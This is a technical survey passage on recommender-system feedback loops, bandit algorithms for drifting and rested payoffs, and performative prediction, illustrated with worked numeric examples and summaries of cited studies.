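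These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that growth is proportional. Under the click rule with δ = 0.01, an interest that starts at 1 and follows its average path reaches only about 5 after 500 displays. After that, it rises by almost 0.01 per display, because the user clicks nearly every time.

### Why accuracy and exploration can speed the loop

Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 available items at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five selection rules over 30 runs and measured how far the user's interests had moved per step. The table lists the rules from fastest to slowest degeneration.

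| Rule | Items it displays |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the highest δ |
| Oracle | Those with the highest true interest at that moment |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws for their click rates |
| Upper confidence bound | Items never displayed before, then those with the highest click rate plus uncertainty bonus |
| Random choice | Any five, with equal chances |

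Every rule except random choice soon narrowed the displays to about five items. Showing the same five items throughout would display each one 5,000 times, compared with about 250 times for each of the 100 items under random choice.

A more accurate model can speed the loop because it is better at finding what the user already likes. The user clicks those items, the clicks raise the user's interest in them, and the model then ranks them even higher. A less accurate model shows some items that the user is less likely to click, which slows the growth of the favourites. The optimal oracle, which degenerates fastest, also collects the most clicks in the long run, so a company that measured regret in clicks would rate it as the best policy.

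Random exploration usually slows degeneration by spreading out the displays, but it can also speed it up by revealing items in which the user's interest grows quickly. Suppose a system has one slot and two items. The user's interest in item A starts at 0.9, with a δ of 0.001, and interest in item B starts at 0.5, with a δ of 0.009. An oracle that ranks by current interest would keep displaying A, and interest in A would reach about 5 after 5,000 displays. If random noise occasionally put B in the slot, B could overtake A, and 5,000 displays of B would raise interest in it to about 44. In simulations of 20,000 steps, Jiang and colleagues found that as they added more noise to the oracle's ranking, degeneration first sped up and then slowed.

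### Why the pool of items must grow

A system can limit degeneration by capping how often it displays each item. If it displays five items per step and no item more than 100 times, it needs at least 250 items for 5,000 steps and 500 items for 10,000 steps. The pool of items must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. If it grows more slowly, the system must display some items a number of times that rises without limit, and users' interest in those items can also change without limit.

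Linear growth makes a cap possible, but the system still has to use the new items. In the simulation, both oracles degenerated even when five items joined the pool at every step, because they kept returning to the favourites. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating at this rate of growth. Random choice stopped degenerating even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, and upper confidence bounds nearly did. This is consistent with the argument for linear growth because the run lasted only 10,000 steps. By then the pool held about 600 items, each displayed 83 times on average. Each display moves an interest by at most 0.01, so 83 displays can move it by at most 0.83.

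The requirement also assumes that interest never fades by itself. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added a chance that the user's interest resets to its starting level. If each click or missed click moves interest by 0.005 on average, and the chance of a full reset is 1% at each step, expected interest stays below about 0.5 under their formula, even with a fixed pool. Without resets, interest in a popular item would pass 20 within 5,000 displays. They also showed that unbiased random noise in a user's interests does not stop the loop. Whether a platform needs an endless supply of new items therefore depends on how quickly users lose interest, which Khritankov and Pilkevich leave to be estimated from real behaviour.

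### Users who grow alike while their tastes stay fixed

Users' behaviour can also change when their interests do not. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item from a list, weighing how much they expected to like it against its position. The nth item had a weight of n^(−0.8), so a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it more than 6.3 times as much.

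A click in this simulation reflects the earlier recommendation as well as the user's taste. Chaney and colleagues call this *algorithmic confounding*. If a system doesn't account for the effect of position, its estimates of users' preferences include its own influence. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and computed the Jaccard index, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. If two users have each consumed 50 items and share 20, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. They compared each pair's index with the same users' index under ideal recommendations based on their true tastes.

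When the systems trained only once, after 50 steps, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the systems retrained at each of 90 steps, all except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes warranted. The effect grew with more retraining, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they consumed. Users who lost the most from the recommendations also tended to become the most like their neighbours. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data, much as Ensign and colleagues did for patrol records, made users less alike and served them better.

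Users can become more alike even as each consumes a wider range of things. In simulations with data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individual diversity tended to rise as users took more recommendations, mildly for Amazon and sharply for Last.fm.

### Evidence from films and politics

One of the earliest tests on real users came from MovieLens, a film-rating site run by researchers. Nguyen (2014) divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings, leaving out the first 15 ratings and the three months after them, and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were. Both the recommendations and the films users rated became narrower over time, though Nguyen and Hui call the narrowing of recommendations slight.

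But the range of films narrowed less for users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks than for users who took none. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that a recommender can counteract it. The comparison does show that narrowing can occur without a recommender causing it, but it is weak evidence that a recommender can counteract narrowing, since users chose whether to follow recommendations and adventurous viewers may have been more willing to do so. In a later field experiment on films, *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), access to broader recommendations increased engagement and gave users opportunities to explore films outside their usual range.

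Studies of political content have also found smaller effects than the theory might suggest. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes a researcher who found that randomly following YouTube's recommendations would probably lead to less radical content than people typically watch.

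Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and randomly varied its recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments are a poor test of a process that may take hundreds of displays.

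### Two experiments on live platforms

In the largest recent experiment, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Netflix's recommender among 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the initial version, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. The improved version spread viewing across more titles, lowering a standard index of concentration (the sum of all titles' squared shares) by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles.

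Subscribers with the improved recommender also played 1.2% more distinct titles each, while their total plays rose by only 0.6%, which suggests that better predictions need not narrow what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also about Netflix, estimates that going back to a popularity ranking or to the matrix factorisation of a decade earlier would greatly reduce diversity. Both were among the methods that made users more alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, so some of the problem may be specific to older algorithms.

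The Netflix experiment measured what people played, so it cannot show whether their interests changed. Both groups also had a personalised recommender, so the comparison shows the effect of improving a recommender, not of having one. All the authors worked for Netflix.

An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform gives better evidence of a loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a spring 2022 campaign of videos in which celebrities urged late-night viewers to go to bed. The platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users until each had received one. They followed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 controls.

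Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, the opposite of the campaign's aim. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% above the control group's level. The mix of recommended videos also changed. Games, for example, took up about 3.9% more of the feed than in the control group, during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. The boost affected at most about one video in 400 on a typical day.

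Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The boosted videos produced new clicks, and the system then changed what it showed. As evidence, they report that categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content gained the most recommendations. Users also watched more of what the system recommended in almost every category. That increase did not follow the same pattern, and it could reflect better matching of videos to users. Viewing of live streams, which the video recommender does not control, did not change.

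The evidence that late-night use increased is convincing. The standard errors treat each day of a user's activity as independent, which overstates precision, but the campaign-week effect would remain clear even if eight days of data from one user counted as only one. The explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues did not observe the recommender's internal model, and they concede that the videos may have strengthened users' general attachment to the platform. They also report that the feed changed most for users with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity content, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

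### Assumptions about users that remain unmeasured

None of these experiments measured δ, the change in interest that a display causes. Researchers do not know how often it is positive, how much it differs between people, or whether a display without a click lowers interest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest is hidden and that a study would need a good proxy for it. Clicks are a poor proxy because they also depend on an item's position and on what the recommender has learned.

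Rising clicks may also mean that people are discovering tastes they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn their preferences by consuming, and finds that their judgements can shift as if their tastes were changing. The difference matters when training on old clicks, because only a change in tastes makes some of them wrong as labels. The same problem arises for chat assistants trained on user approval.

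The model also assumes that interest in one item does not affect interest in another, and that users do not resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) considers people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes, which would weaken the loop. Measuring how many people do this, and how consistently, would require data on real users.

A more direct test would freeze the recommender's model, randomly vary how often people see one category for several weeks, and then have everyone choose from the same menu. Any difference between the groups' choices would have to come from the users, because the model could not have learned anything in the meantime, though the difference could reflect either new tastes or existing ones that users had just discovered. Offering the menu again after several months without the category would show how fast the difference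 fades, and so whether the resets that Khritankov and Pilkevich assume are common enough to stop the loop.

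## Bandit algorithms that forget old observations

The upper confidence bound rule and Thompson sampling give a payoff from the first round as much weight as one from the most recent. Old clicks can therefore keep a category's estimated payoff high long after users lose interest in it. The simplest remedy is to give old observations less weight or delete them. This works well when payoffs drift regardless of the learner's choices, but it can fail badly when those choices cause the drift.

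### Discounts and sliding windows

Researchers call each option in a bandit problem an *arm*, after the lever of a slot machine. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two ways of forgetting. In *discounted UCB* (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), the weight of every past observation shrinks by a factor γ, slightly below 1, after each round. For payoffs between 0 and 1, each round has four steps:

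1. For each arm, add up the weights of its past plays to get a discounted count N.
2. Compute the arm's average payoff using the same weights.
3. Add a bonus of 2√(ξ ln n / N), where n is the sum of all the arms' counts and ξ is a constant that controls exploration.
4. Play the arm with the highest total.

If γ is 0.99, a payoff from 100 rounds ago has a weight of 0.37, and n never exceeds 100. While an arm goes unplayed, its past payoffs lose weight, so its bonus grows until the algorithm plays it again.

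*Sliding-window UCB* gives full weight to the last τ rounds and ignores earlier ones. Once τ rounds have passed, an arm's exploration bonus is √(ξ ln τ / N), where N is the number of times the arm was played in that window.

An algorithm that forgets must keep relearning which arms are bad. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.6, another has 0.4, and ξ is 0.5. With a window of 100 rounds, the two arms' totals are equal when the worse arm has about 17 plays in the window, so it gets about 17% of all plays for as long as the algorithm runs. With a window of 1,000 rounds, it gets about 5%. Ordinary UCB with the same constant would play the worse arm only about 94 times in 10,000 rounds.

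Forgetting old observations helps when payoffs change. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms for 10,000 rounds. The first paid out 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third paid out 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid out 90%. Ordinary UCB switched to the third arm soon after it improved, because it had rarely played that arm and so gave it a large bonus. But when the third arm fell back to 40%, ordinary UCB took a very long time to return to the first. If we ignore the bonuses, an average of 90% over 2,000 plays takes another 8,000 plays at 40% to fall to 50%. The two algorithms that forget old observations wasted much less time, although Garivier and Moulines had tuned them for the length of the simulation and the number of changes.

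They also proved that forgetful algorithms cannot avoid this loss by exploring less. The less often an algorithm plays arms that look bad, the longer it can miss an improvement in one of them. An algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows only as ln T when payoffs are constant, as ordinary UCB's does, has regret of at least order T / ln T for some changing payoffs. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √T in both situations.

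### How much to remember

A short window makes estimates noisy, while a long one makes them out of date. Suppose that an arm's payoff drifts steadily by 0.001 per round and that the learner observes it every round. The observations in a window of w rounds are about w/2 rounds old on average, so their average lags behind the current payoff by 0.001 × w/2. If we take the noise to be 1/√w, the total error is

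0.001w/2 + 1/√w

| Window | Error from drift | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.316 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.032 | 0.53 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best window of 100 rounds. For a drift of d per round, the best window is d^(−2/3) and the error is 1.5 × d^(1/3). If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to 25 rounds and the error would double to 0.30.

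The calculation applies to concept shift. Under covariate shift, old labels stay correct, so deleting them only makes the estimates noisier. This may help explain why keeping old preference data has helped in training language models.

### Variation budgets

The best window depends on how fast payoffs drift, so researchers needed a general measure of drift. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) measures it by finding the largest change in any arm's average payoff between each round and the next, then adding up these changes. The *variation budget* V is an upper limit on this sum. It allows for slow drift, a few large jumps or any mixture of the two.

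Besbes and colleagues measure performance by *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with an oracle that plays the best arm in every round. An oracle that must stick to one arm is a much weaker benchmark when the best arm keeps changing. With K arms and T rounds, they prove that the lowest worst-case dynamic regret any algorithm can guarantee is of the order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Their algorithm, Rexp3, achieves this to within a small factor that depends on the number of arms. It runs a standard bandit algorithm for a fixed number of rounds, then discards everything it has learned and starts again. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed that versions of UCB with periodic resets, sliding windows or discounting also achieve the optimal order.

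The powers of V and T follow from the window calculation. If payoffs use up the budget evenly, they drift by V/T per round, which gives an error of 1.5 × (V/T)^(1/3) per round. Over T rounds this adds up to 1.5 × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If V stays fixed while the number of rounds grows eightfold, the bound on regret grows fourfold, so the bound on average regret per round halves. But if payoffs keep changing at a steady pace, V also grows eightfold, and so does the bound on regret. In the worst case, the learner's average regret per round then doesn't shrink, however many rounds it plays.

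The bound describes an especially difficult case. In the proof, one arm is slightly better than the others for a while, but the gap is too small for the learner to identify it reliably before another arm, chosen at random, replaces it. Real payoffs may be easier to track. But the predicted rates may take a long time to appear. When Besbes and colleagues let V grow with √T in simulations, regret grew roughly as T^0.92, faster than the predicted T^0.83.

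### When nobody knows the drift in advance

Setting Rexp3's restart interval requires knowing V, and setting Garivier and Moulines's window requires knowing the number of changes. A second bandit algorithm can instead choose the window, an approach called BOB, for "bandit over bandit". *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) reports that BOB had much lower regret than sliding-window UCB in a simulation where the budget grew with time and neither algorithm was given the budget.

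AdSwitch, a 2019 algorithm, sets aside arms that look bad but schedules further tests of them in case they have improved. According to Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, AdSwitch achieves the best possible rate without being given either the number of changes or the variation budget.

Many changes in payoffs do not matter because the same arm remains the best. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) gives a method whose regret over T rounds with K arms is of order √(KT(S + 1)), apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the best arm changes. The method does not need to know S. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and one change of best arm, the formula gives 200. If S instead counted every change in payoffs, and there were 100, the formula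 would give about 1,420.

Even perfectly accurate observations do not remove the need to keep checking. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, considers payoffs without any noise, so that one play reveals an arm's current value exactly. The learner must still revisit the other arms because one of them may have overtaken its favourite. If the learner knows V, the lowest worst-case regret is of the order

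K + √(KT) × min(V, √V)

or T if that is smaller. With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1, this is about 326. With a budget of 0.1, it is about 42.

A small known budget helps so much because it lets the learner drop some arms permanently. No arm's payoff can move by more than V in total, so an arm that starts more than 2V below the best can never overtake it. A learner that does not know V cannot safely drop any arm. Zhang proves that a single algorithm for every budget must, in the worst case, have regret higher by a factor of at least the order of (T/K)^(1/4), or about 5.6 in this example. Similarly, a team that wants to stop reviewing one kind of output permanently would need a limit on how much that kind could change.

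### Comparisons instead of payoffs

Reviewers of language-model outputs often say which of two answers is better, without scoring either. A *duelling bandit* problem has the same kind of feedback. In each round, the learner picks two arms and observes only which one wins. If one arm beats every other arm more than half the time, it is called the *Condorcet winner* and is usually the benchmark.

Suppose the Condorcet winner beats arm A 70% of the time and arm B 60% of the time, which are margins of 0.20 and 0.10 over an even chance. A duel between A and B then has a regret of 0.15, the average of the two margins. A duel between the winner and itself has no regret but provides no information.

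*ANACONDA* (2022) uses an example with two arms to show why the benchmark must change over time. Arm 1 always wins in the first half and always loses in the second. A learner that chooses arm 1 throughout has almost no regret relative to any fixed arm, because its wins and losses cancel out. Relative to the current winner, its regret is 0.5 in every round of the second half, or 250 in total over 1,000 rounds.

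Drift is not fundamentally harder to follow from comparisons than from numerical payoffs. For K options and T rounds, *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) proves a regret bound of order √(SKT), where S measures how often the preferences switch. It also proves a bound of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V limits the total variation in preferences, and gives matching lower bounds for both. The second rate is the same as the one Besbes and colleagues found for numerical payoffs. Both results assume that preferences change by themselves, so neither covers a policy whose training changes what reviewers prefer.

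### Information that will soon expire

Windows and discounts improve the estimate of current payoffs, but they do not account for how long a new observation will stay useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates the problem with two coins that pay $1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a new coin from the bag.

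One toss reveals which type the second coin is, but that information will almost certainly be useless in the next round. Thompson sampling still tosses the second coin about half the time, because its random draw for that coin is often 1. It earns at most 75 cents per round on average, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents. A sliding window does not solve this problem, because the algorithm's estimate for the second coin would remain uncertain and it would keep testing that coin.

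The value of the toss depends on how often the coin changes. If the chance of replacement is q, a coin that has just landed heads has a 1 − q/2 chance of landing heads next time. This exceeds 99% only if q is below 2%. Otherwise, the result of the toss could not change the next decision, so it is worth nothing. If the coin were never replaced, the first toss would lose 49 cents on average but have an even chance of adding 1 cent to every later round. On average, it would take 98 further rounds to recover the loss.

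Liu and colleagues propose *predictive sampling*, which works as follows:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of all future payoffs, given what the learner has seen so far.
2. Estimate each arm's current payoff as if that sequence were true.
3. Play the arm with the highest estimate.

If the second coin is replaced almost every round, its future tosses reveal little about the current coin. The estimate therefore stays between 0.245 and 0.755, and the algorithm always tosses the first coin. Predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling if payoffs never change, because the imagined future then reveals each arm's true rate. It beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues simulated.

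Predictive sampling treats short-lived information as less valuable, as a labelling plan should when the model will soon change. But it requires a probability model of future payoffs, and Liu and colleagues assume that payoffs evolve in the same way whichever arm the learner plays. The method can therefore account for a label expiring, but not for how training on that label affects later payoffs.

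### Arms that wear out

An arm is *restless* if its average payoff changes over time whether or not the learner plays it (exogenous drift), and *rested* if its payoff changes only when the learner plays it (endogenous drift). If μ(t, n) is the average payoff in round t of an arm played n times so far, μ depends only on t for a restless arm and only on n for a rested arm. A news story that goes out of date is restless, while a music genre that bores a listener through repetition is rested.

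Arms whose payoffs never rise are called *rotting*. Seznec and colleagues found that one algorithm, RAW-UCB, achieves near-optimal regret on these arms whether they are all restless or all rested, without being told which. For each arm, it computes an upper confidence bound from the latest play, another from the latest two plays, and so on, and uses the lowest. This works because payoffs never rise, so apart from noise, any average of an arm's past payoffs is at least as high as its next payoff.

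The guarantee no longer holds if one arm is restless and another is rested. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds the restless arm gives a reward of 0.5 until round 500 and then nothing, while the rested arm gives 1 for its first 500 plays and then nothing. Always choosing the higher reward means playing the rested arm first, for a total of 500. Playing the restless arm for the first 500 rounds and then switching gives 750, because the rested arm still has its 500 rewards of 1. But if the rested arm's reward never dropped, switching would still give 750, while playing the rested arm throughout would give 1,000. An algorithm cannot determine in advance which case it faces. Seznec and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, some problem of this kind causes regret of at least about T/8 over T rounds.

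Someone allocating labels may well face this mixture. Users change their questions for reasons unrelated to the labelling, while labelling one kind of answer can fix its faults, so that further labels on it help less.

### Arms that improve with use

*Rising* arms have rewards that increase, usually with diminishing gains. With these arms, a deeper problem appears in comparing the learner to the best arm in each round. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 0.01 multiplied by the number of times the learner has played it, up to 1.

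Always choosing the steady arm earns 500. Always choosing the rising arm earns 950.5, with 50.5 from the first 100 rounds and 900 from the rest. But under a round-by-round benchmark, the first 49 plays of the rising arm count as losses totalling 12.25, because the steady arm would have given a higher reward in those rounds. Always choosing the steady arm produces no losses, because the rising arm would never give more than 0.01 on its next play. The benchmark therefore ranks always choosing the steady arm higher, even though it earns 450.5 less.

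*Policy regret* avoids this mistake by comparing the learner's total with what another policy would have earned from the payoffs that policy's own choices would have produced. Performative regret applies a similar idea to models that shift their own data. Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) use policy regret in *Stochastic Rising Bandits* and point out that standard guarantees against adversarial payoffs do not cover it. For restless arms, always taking the highest current payoff is optimal. For rested arms whose payoffs never decline, the best plan is to play one arm throughout, and the choice of arm depends on the number of rounds. In the example, the two arms earn the same total over 99 rounds, and the steady arm is better over any shorter period.

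Metelli and colleagues' algorithm for rested arms, R-ed-UCB, looks at an arm's recent improvement as well as its recent payoff. Without noise, its score for an arm with n plays in round t is

latest payoff + (t − n) × latest increase

If gains diminish, this score is never lower than the reward the arm would give after t plays. In the example, the algorithm starts by playing each arm twice. The steady arm then scores 0.5 and the rising arm scores 0.01t, so the algorithm switches to the rising arm after round 50. The total reward is 926.5, only 24 less than the best possible.

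Forgetful algorithms can still do well on rising arms, but they have no guarantee of doing so. On 15 randomly generated rested arms, a sliding-window version of Thompson sampling finished with the lowest regret, and R-ed-UCB came second. Metelli and colleagues then designed a pair of arms in which the better one shows its advantage only after many plays. R-ed-UCB adapted after about 20,000 rounds, whereas the sliding-window algorithm began to react only after about 100,000. R-ed-UCB also did better than the alternatives in a more realistic test, where the arms were seven programs that learned to classify film reviews and each program trained only when the algorithm chose it.

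Diminishing gains matter because they limit how much an unpromising arm can improve later. Without them, an arm might give no reward for 300 plays and then a reward of 1 on every later play, and Metelli and colleagues prove that regret can then grow in proportion to T for any learner. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) extends this kind of result to arms with diminishing gains. An arm may improve so slowly that the learner must use a sizeable share of its rounds to find out whether that arm will overtake the others. R-ed-UCB's guarantee is useful only if the gains shrink quickly enough.

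Pulling a rested arm changes only that arm's payoff, but training a language model on one kind of output can change how it handles every other kind. Metelli and colleagues mention a version of their problem in which all the arms update one shared set of parameters, but leave it to future work.

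## Retraining on data the model itself has shifted

Unlike the bandits in the previous section, which keep a separate record for each arm, a predictive model has one set of parameters, so a single update can change all its predictions at once. People's reactions to those predictions can then change the data that arrive next. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining on the new data. According to the theory of *performative prediction*, repeated retraining converges under some conditions, but the resulting model may not be the best one available.

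Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the prediction helps cause the default.

### Stable models and optimal models

The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that follows the deployment of a model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on an example z. The theory needs a way to score one model on data that another model generated:

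DPR(φ, θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(φ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk (DPR). The *performative risk* of a model is its loss on the data it generates, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data the stable model generates. A developer can check stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether the parameters change. Checking optimality is harder because optimality depends on the data other models would have generated. In their later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data a stable model generates never contradict it, even when a better model exists.

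Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea of a stable prediction to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, asked whether a published forecast can come true if people react to it. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote. The actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If the actual share changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the share that results from publishing it.

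### An example with football videos

Suppose a recommender chooses an amount θ of football videos to show, and z is users' interest in football. Its loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ

where zθ is the benefit of showing football and θ²/2 is the cost of crowding out other videos. Interest grows with exposure, so that z averages 1 + 0.25θ.

Retraining treats the latest data as fixed. The loss on that data is lowest when θ equals the average interest, so each round sets θ to 1 plus 0.25 times its previous value. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, 1.25 and 1.3125, and approaches the stable model at θ = 4/3.

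The performative risk also counts the effect of θ on interest:

PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ

It is lowest at θ = 2, where it equals −1. At the stable model it is about −0.89.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, doing well on current data, from *steering*, moving the data to where a low loss is possible. On the data the stable model generates, switching from 4/3 to 2 would worsen the loss from −0.89 to −0.67. But the switch would also raise average interest from 1.33 to 1.5, which improves the loss by 0.33. Retraining never leads to the switch because it leaves out this second effect.

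"Optimal" therefore means only that the loss is low. The optimal recommender here lowers its loss by making people more interested in football. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the loss reflects what is good for them.

Steering outcomes can reduce the loss even when the loss measures only the accuracy of predictions. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With both constants in their example set to 0.2 and a feature X equal to 1 or −1, the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, and the model predicts 0.5 + θX. Retraining under squared error leads to θ = 0.25. When X is 1, this model correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and predicts an 83% chance, although the actual chance is 77%. Its squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin less random.

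### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under conditions on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart, measured by how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
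- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.

If ε < γ/β, retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

The proof starts with two deployed models a distance d apart. The data that result from deploying them differ by at most εd, so the retraining gradients differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, a difference of that size can move the minimum by at most βεd/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, the two retrained models are closer together than the originals were, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

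In the football example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance to the stable model shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, from 4/3 to 1/3 to 1/12. If interest averaged 1 + 1.25θ, retraining from θ = 0 would give 1, 2.25, 3.81 and 5.77, and θ would keep growing. A stable model would still exist at θ = −4, but retraining would move the model away from it unless the model started exactly there.

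Even when the data respond only weakly to the model, retraining may never settle if the other conditions fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is proportional to yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss has no curvature, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

Retraining can also converge on a poor model. If interest averaged 1 + 0.75θ, retraining would converge to θ = 4, yet the performative risk would be −0.25θ² − θ, which falls without limit as θ grows. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, which lets a developer search for its minimum directly. In the football example, the risk is convex when the slope is at most 0.5.

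Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. If θ must lie between 0 and 3, L_z is 3 and the bound is 1.5, while the actual distance is 0.67. The bound is informative only when the response is weak.

All of this assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. With a finite sample, the guarantee of getting within δ of the stable model requires on the order of (1/(εδ))^m examples per round, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. If ε is 0.25 and δ is 0.1, that is 64,000 examples for three dimensions and about 10¹⁶ for ten. These are worst-case figures, and the football recommender would need far fewer examples because it uses only the average of z. But a developer who can label only a few examples cannot rely on the general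 theorem.

### Mixing models when none is stable

Some problems have no stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. A traffic forecast could behave like this if all drivers avoided a road once the predicted congestion reached a threshold. Under squared error, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0.

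In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) allow the developer to choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture generated. Suppose the forecaster predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes are then 0 and 1 equally often, and the average loss is 0.2505. The best fixed prediction for those outcomes is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Moving the two predictions closer together can make the gap between these losses arbitrarily small.

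Farina and Perdomo show that stable mixtures do not require a smooth response. A developer can produce one by running any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero and drawing at random from the deployed models. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. When εβ/γ exceeds 1, it is PPAD-hard, so computer scientists know of no efficient general method and doubt that one exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that, under the original conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, a developer can turn a stable mixture into a single stable model.

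Mixing works only if people respond to the particular model they encounter. Drivers who knew that the forecaster alternated between 0.499 and 0.5 might respond to the average instead, and the two predictions would then produce the same outcome.

### Scoring models that nobody has deployed

Finding an optimal model requires exploration, because the developer doesn't know the distribution map in advance. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that treating each model as an arm of a bandit, with its performative risk as the payoff, wastes information. The bandit approach uses only the deployed model's payoff, but the developer sees a sample of data and can calculate how any other model would have done on it.

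The calculation is not exact, since the other model would have generated different data. But the developer can limit the error. Suppose that model θ is running and θ′ is a candidate. By definition,

PR(θ′) = DPR(θ, θ′) + [DPR(θ′, θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)]

The first term is the candidate's loss on data that the developer already has. The bracket compares the same candidate on two sets of data. These sets differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of difference changes the loss by at most L_z. Therefore

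DPR(θ, θ′) − L_zε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + L_zε‖θ − θ′‖

After several deployments, the developer keeps the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper bounds.

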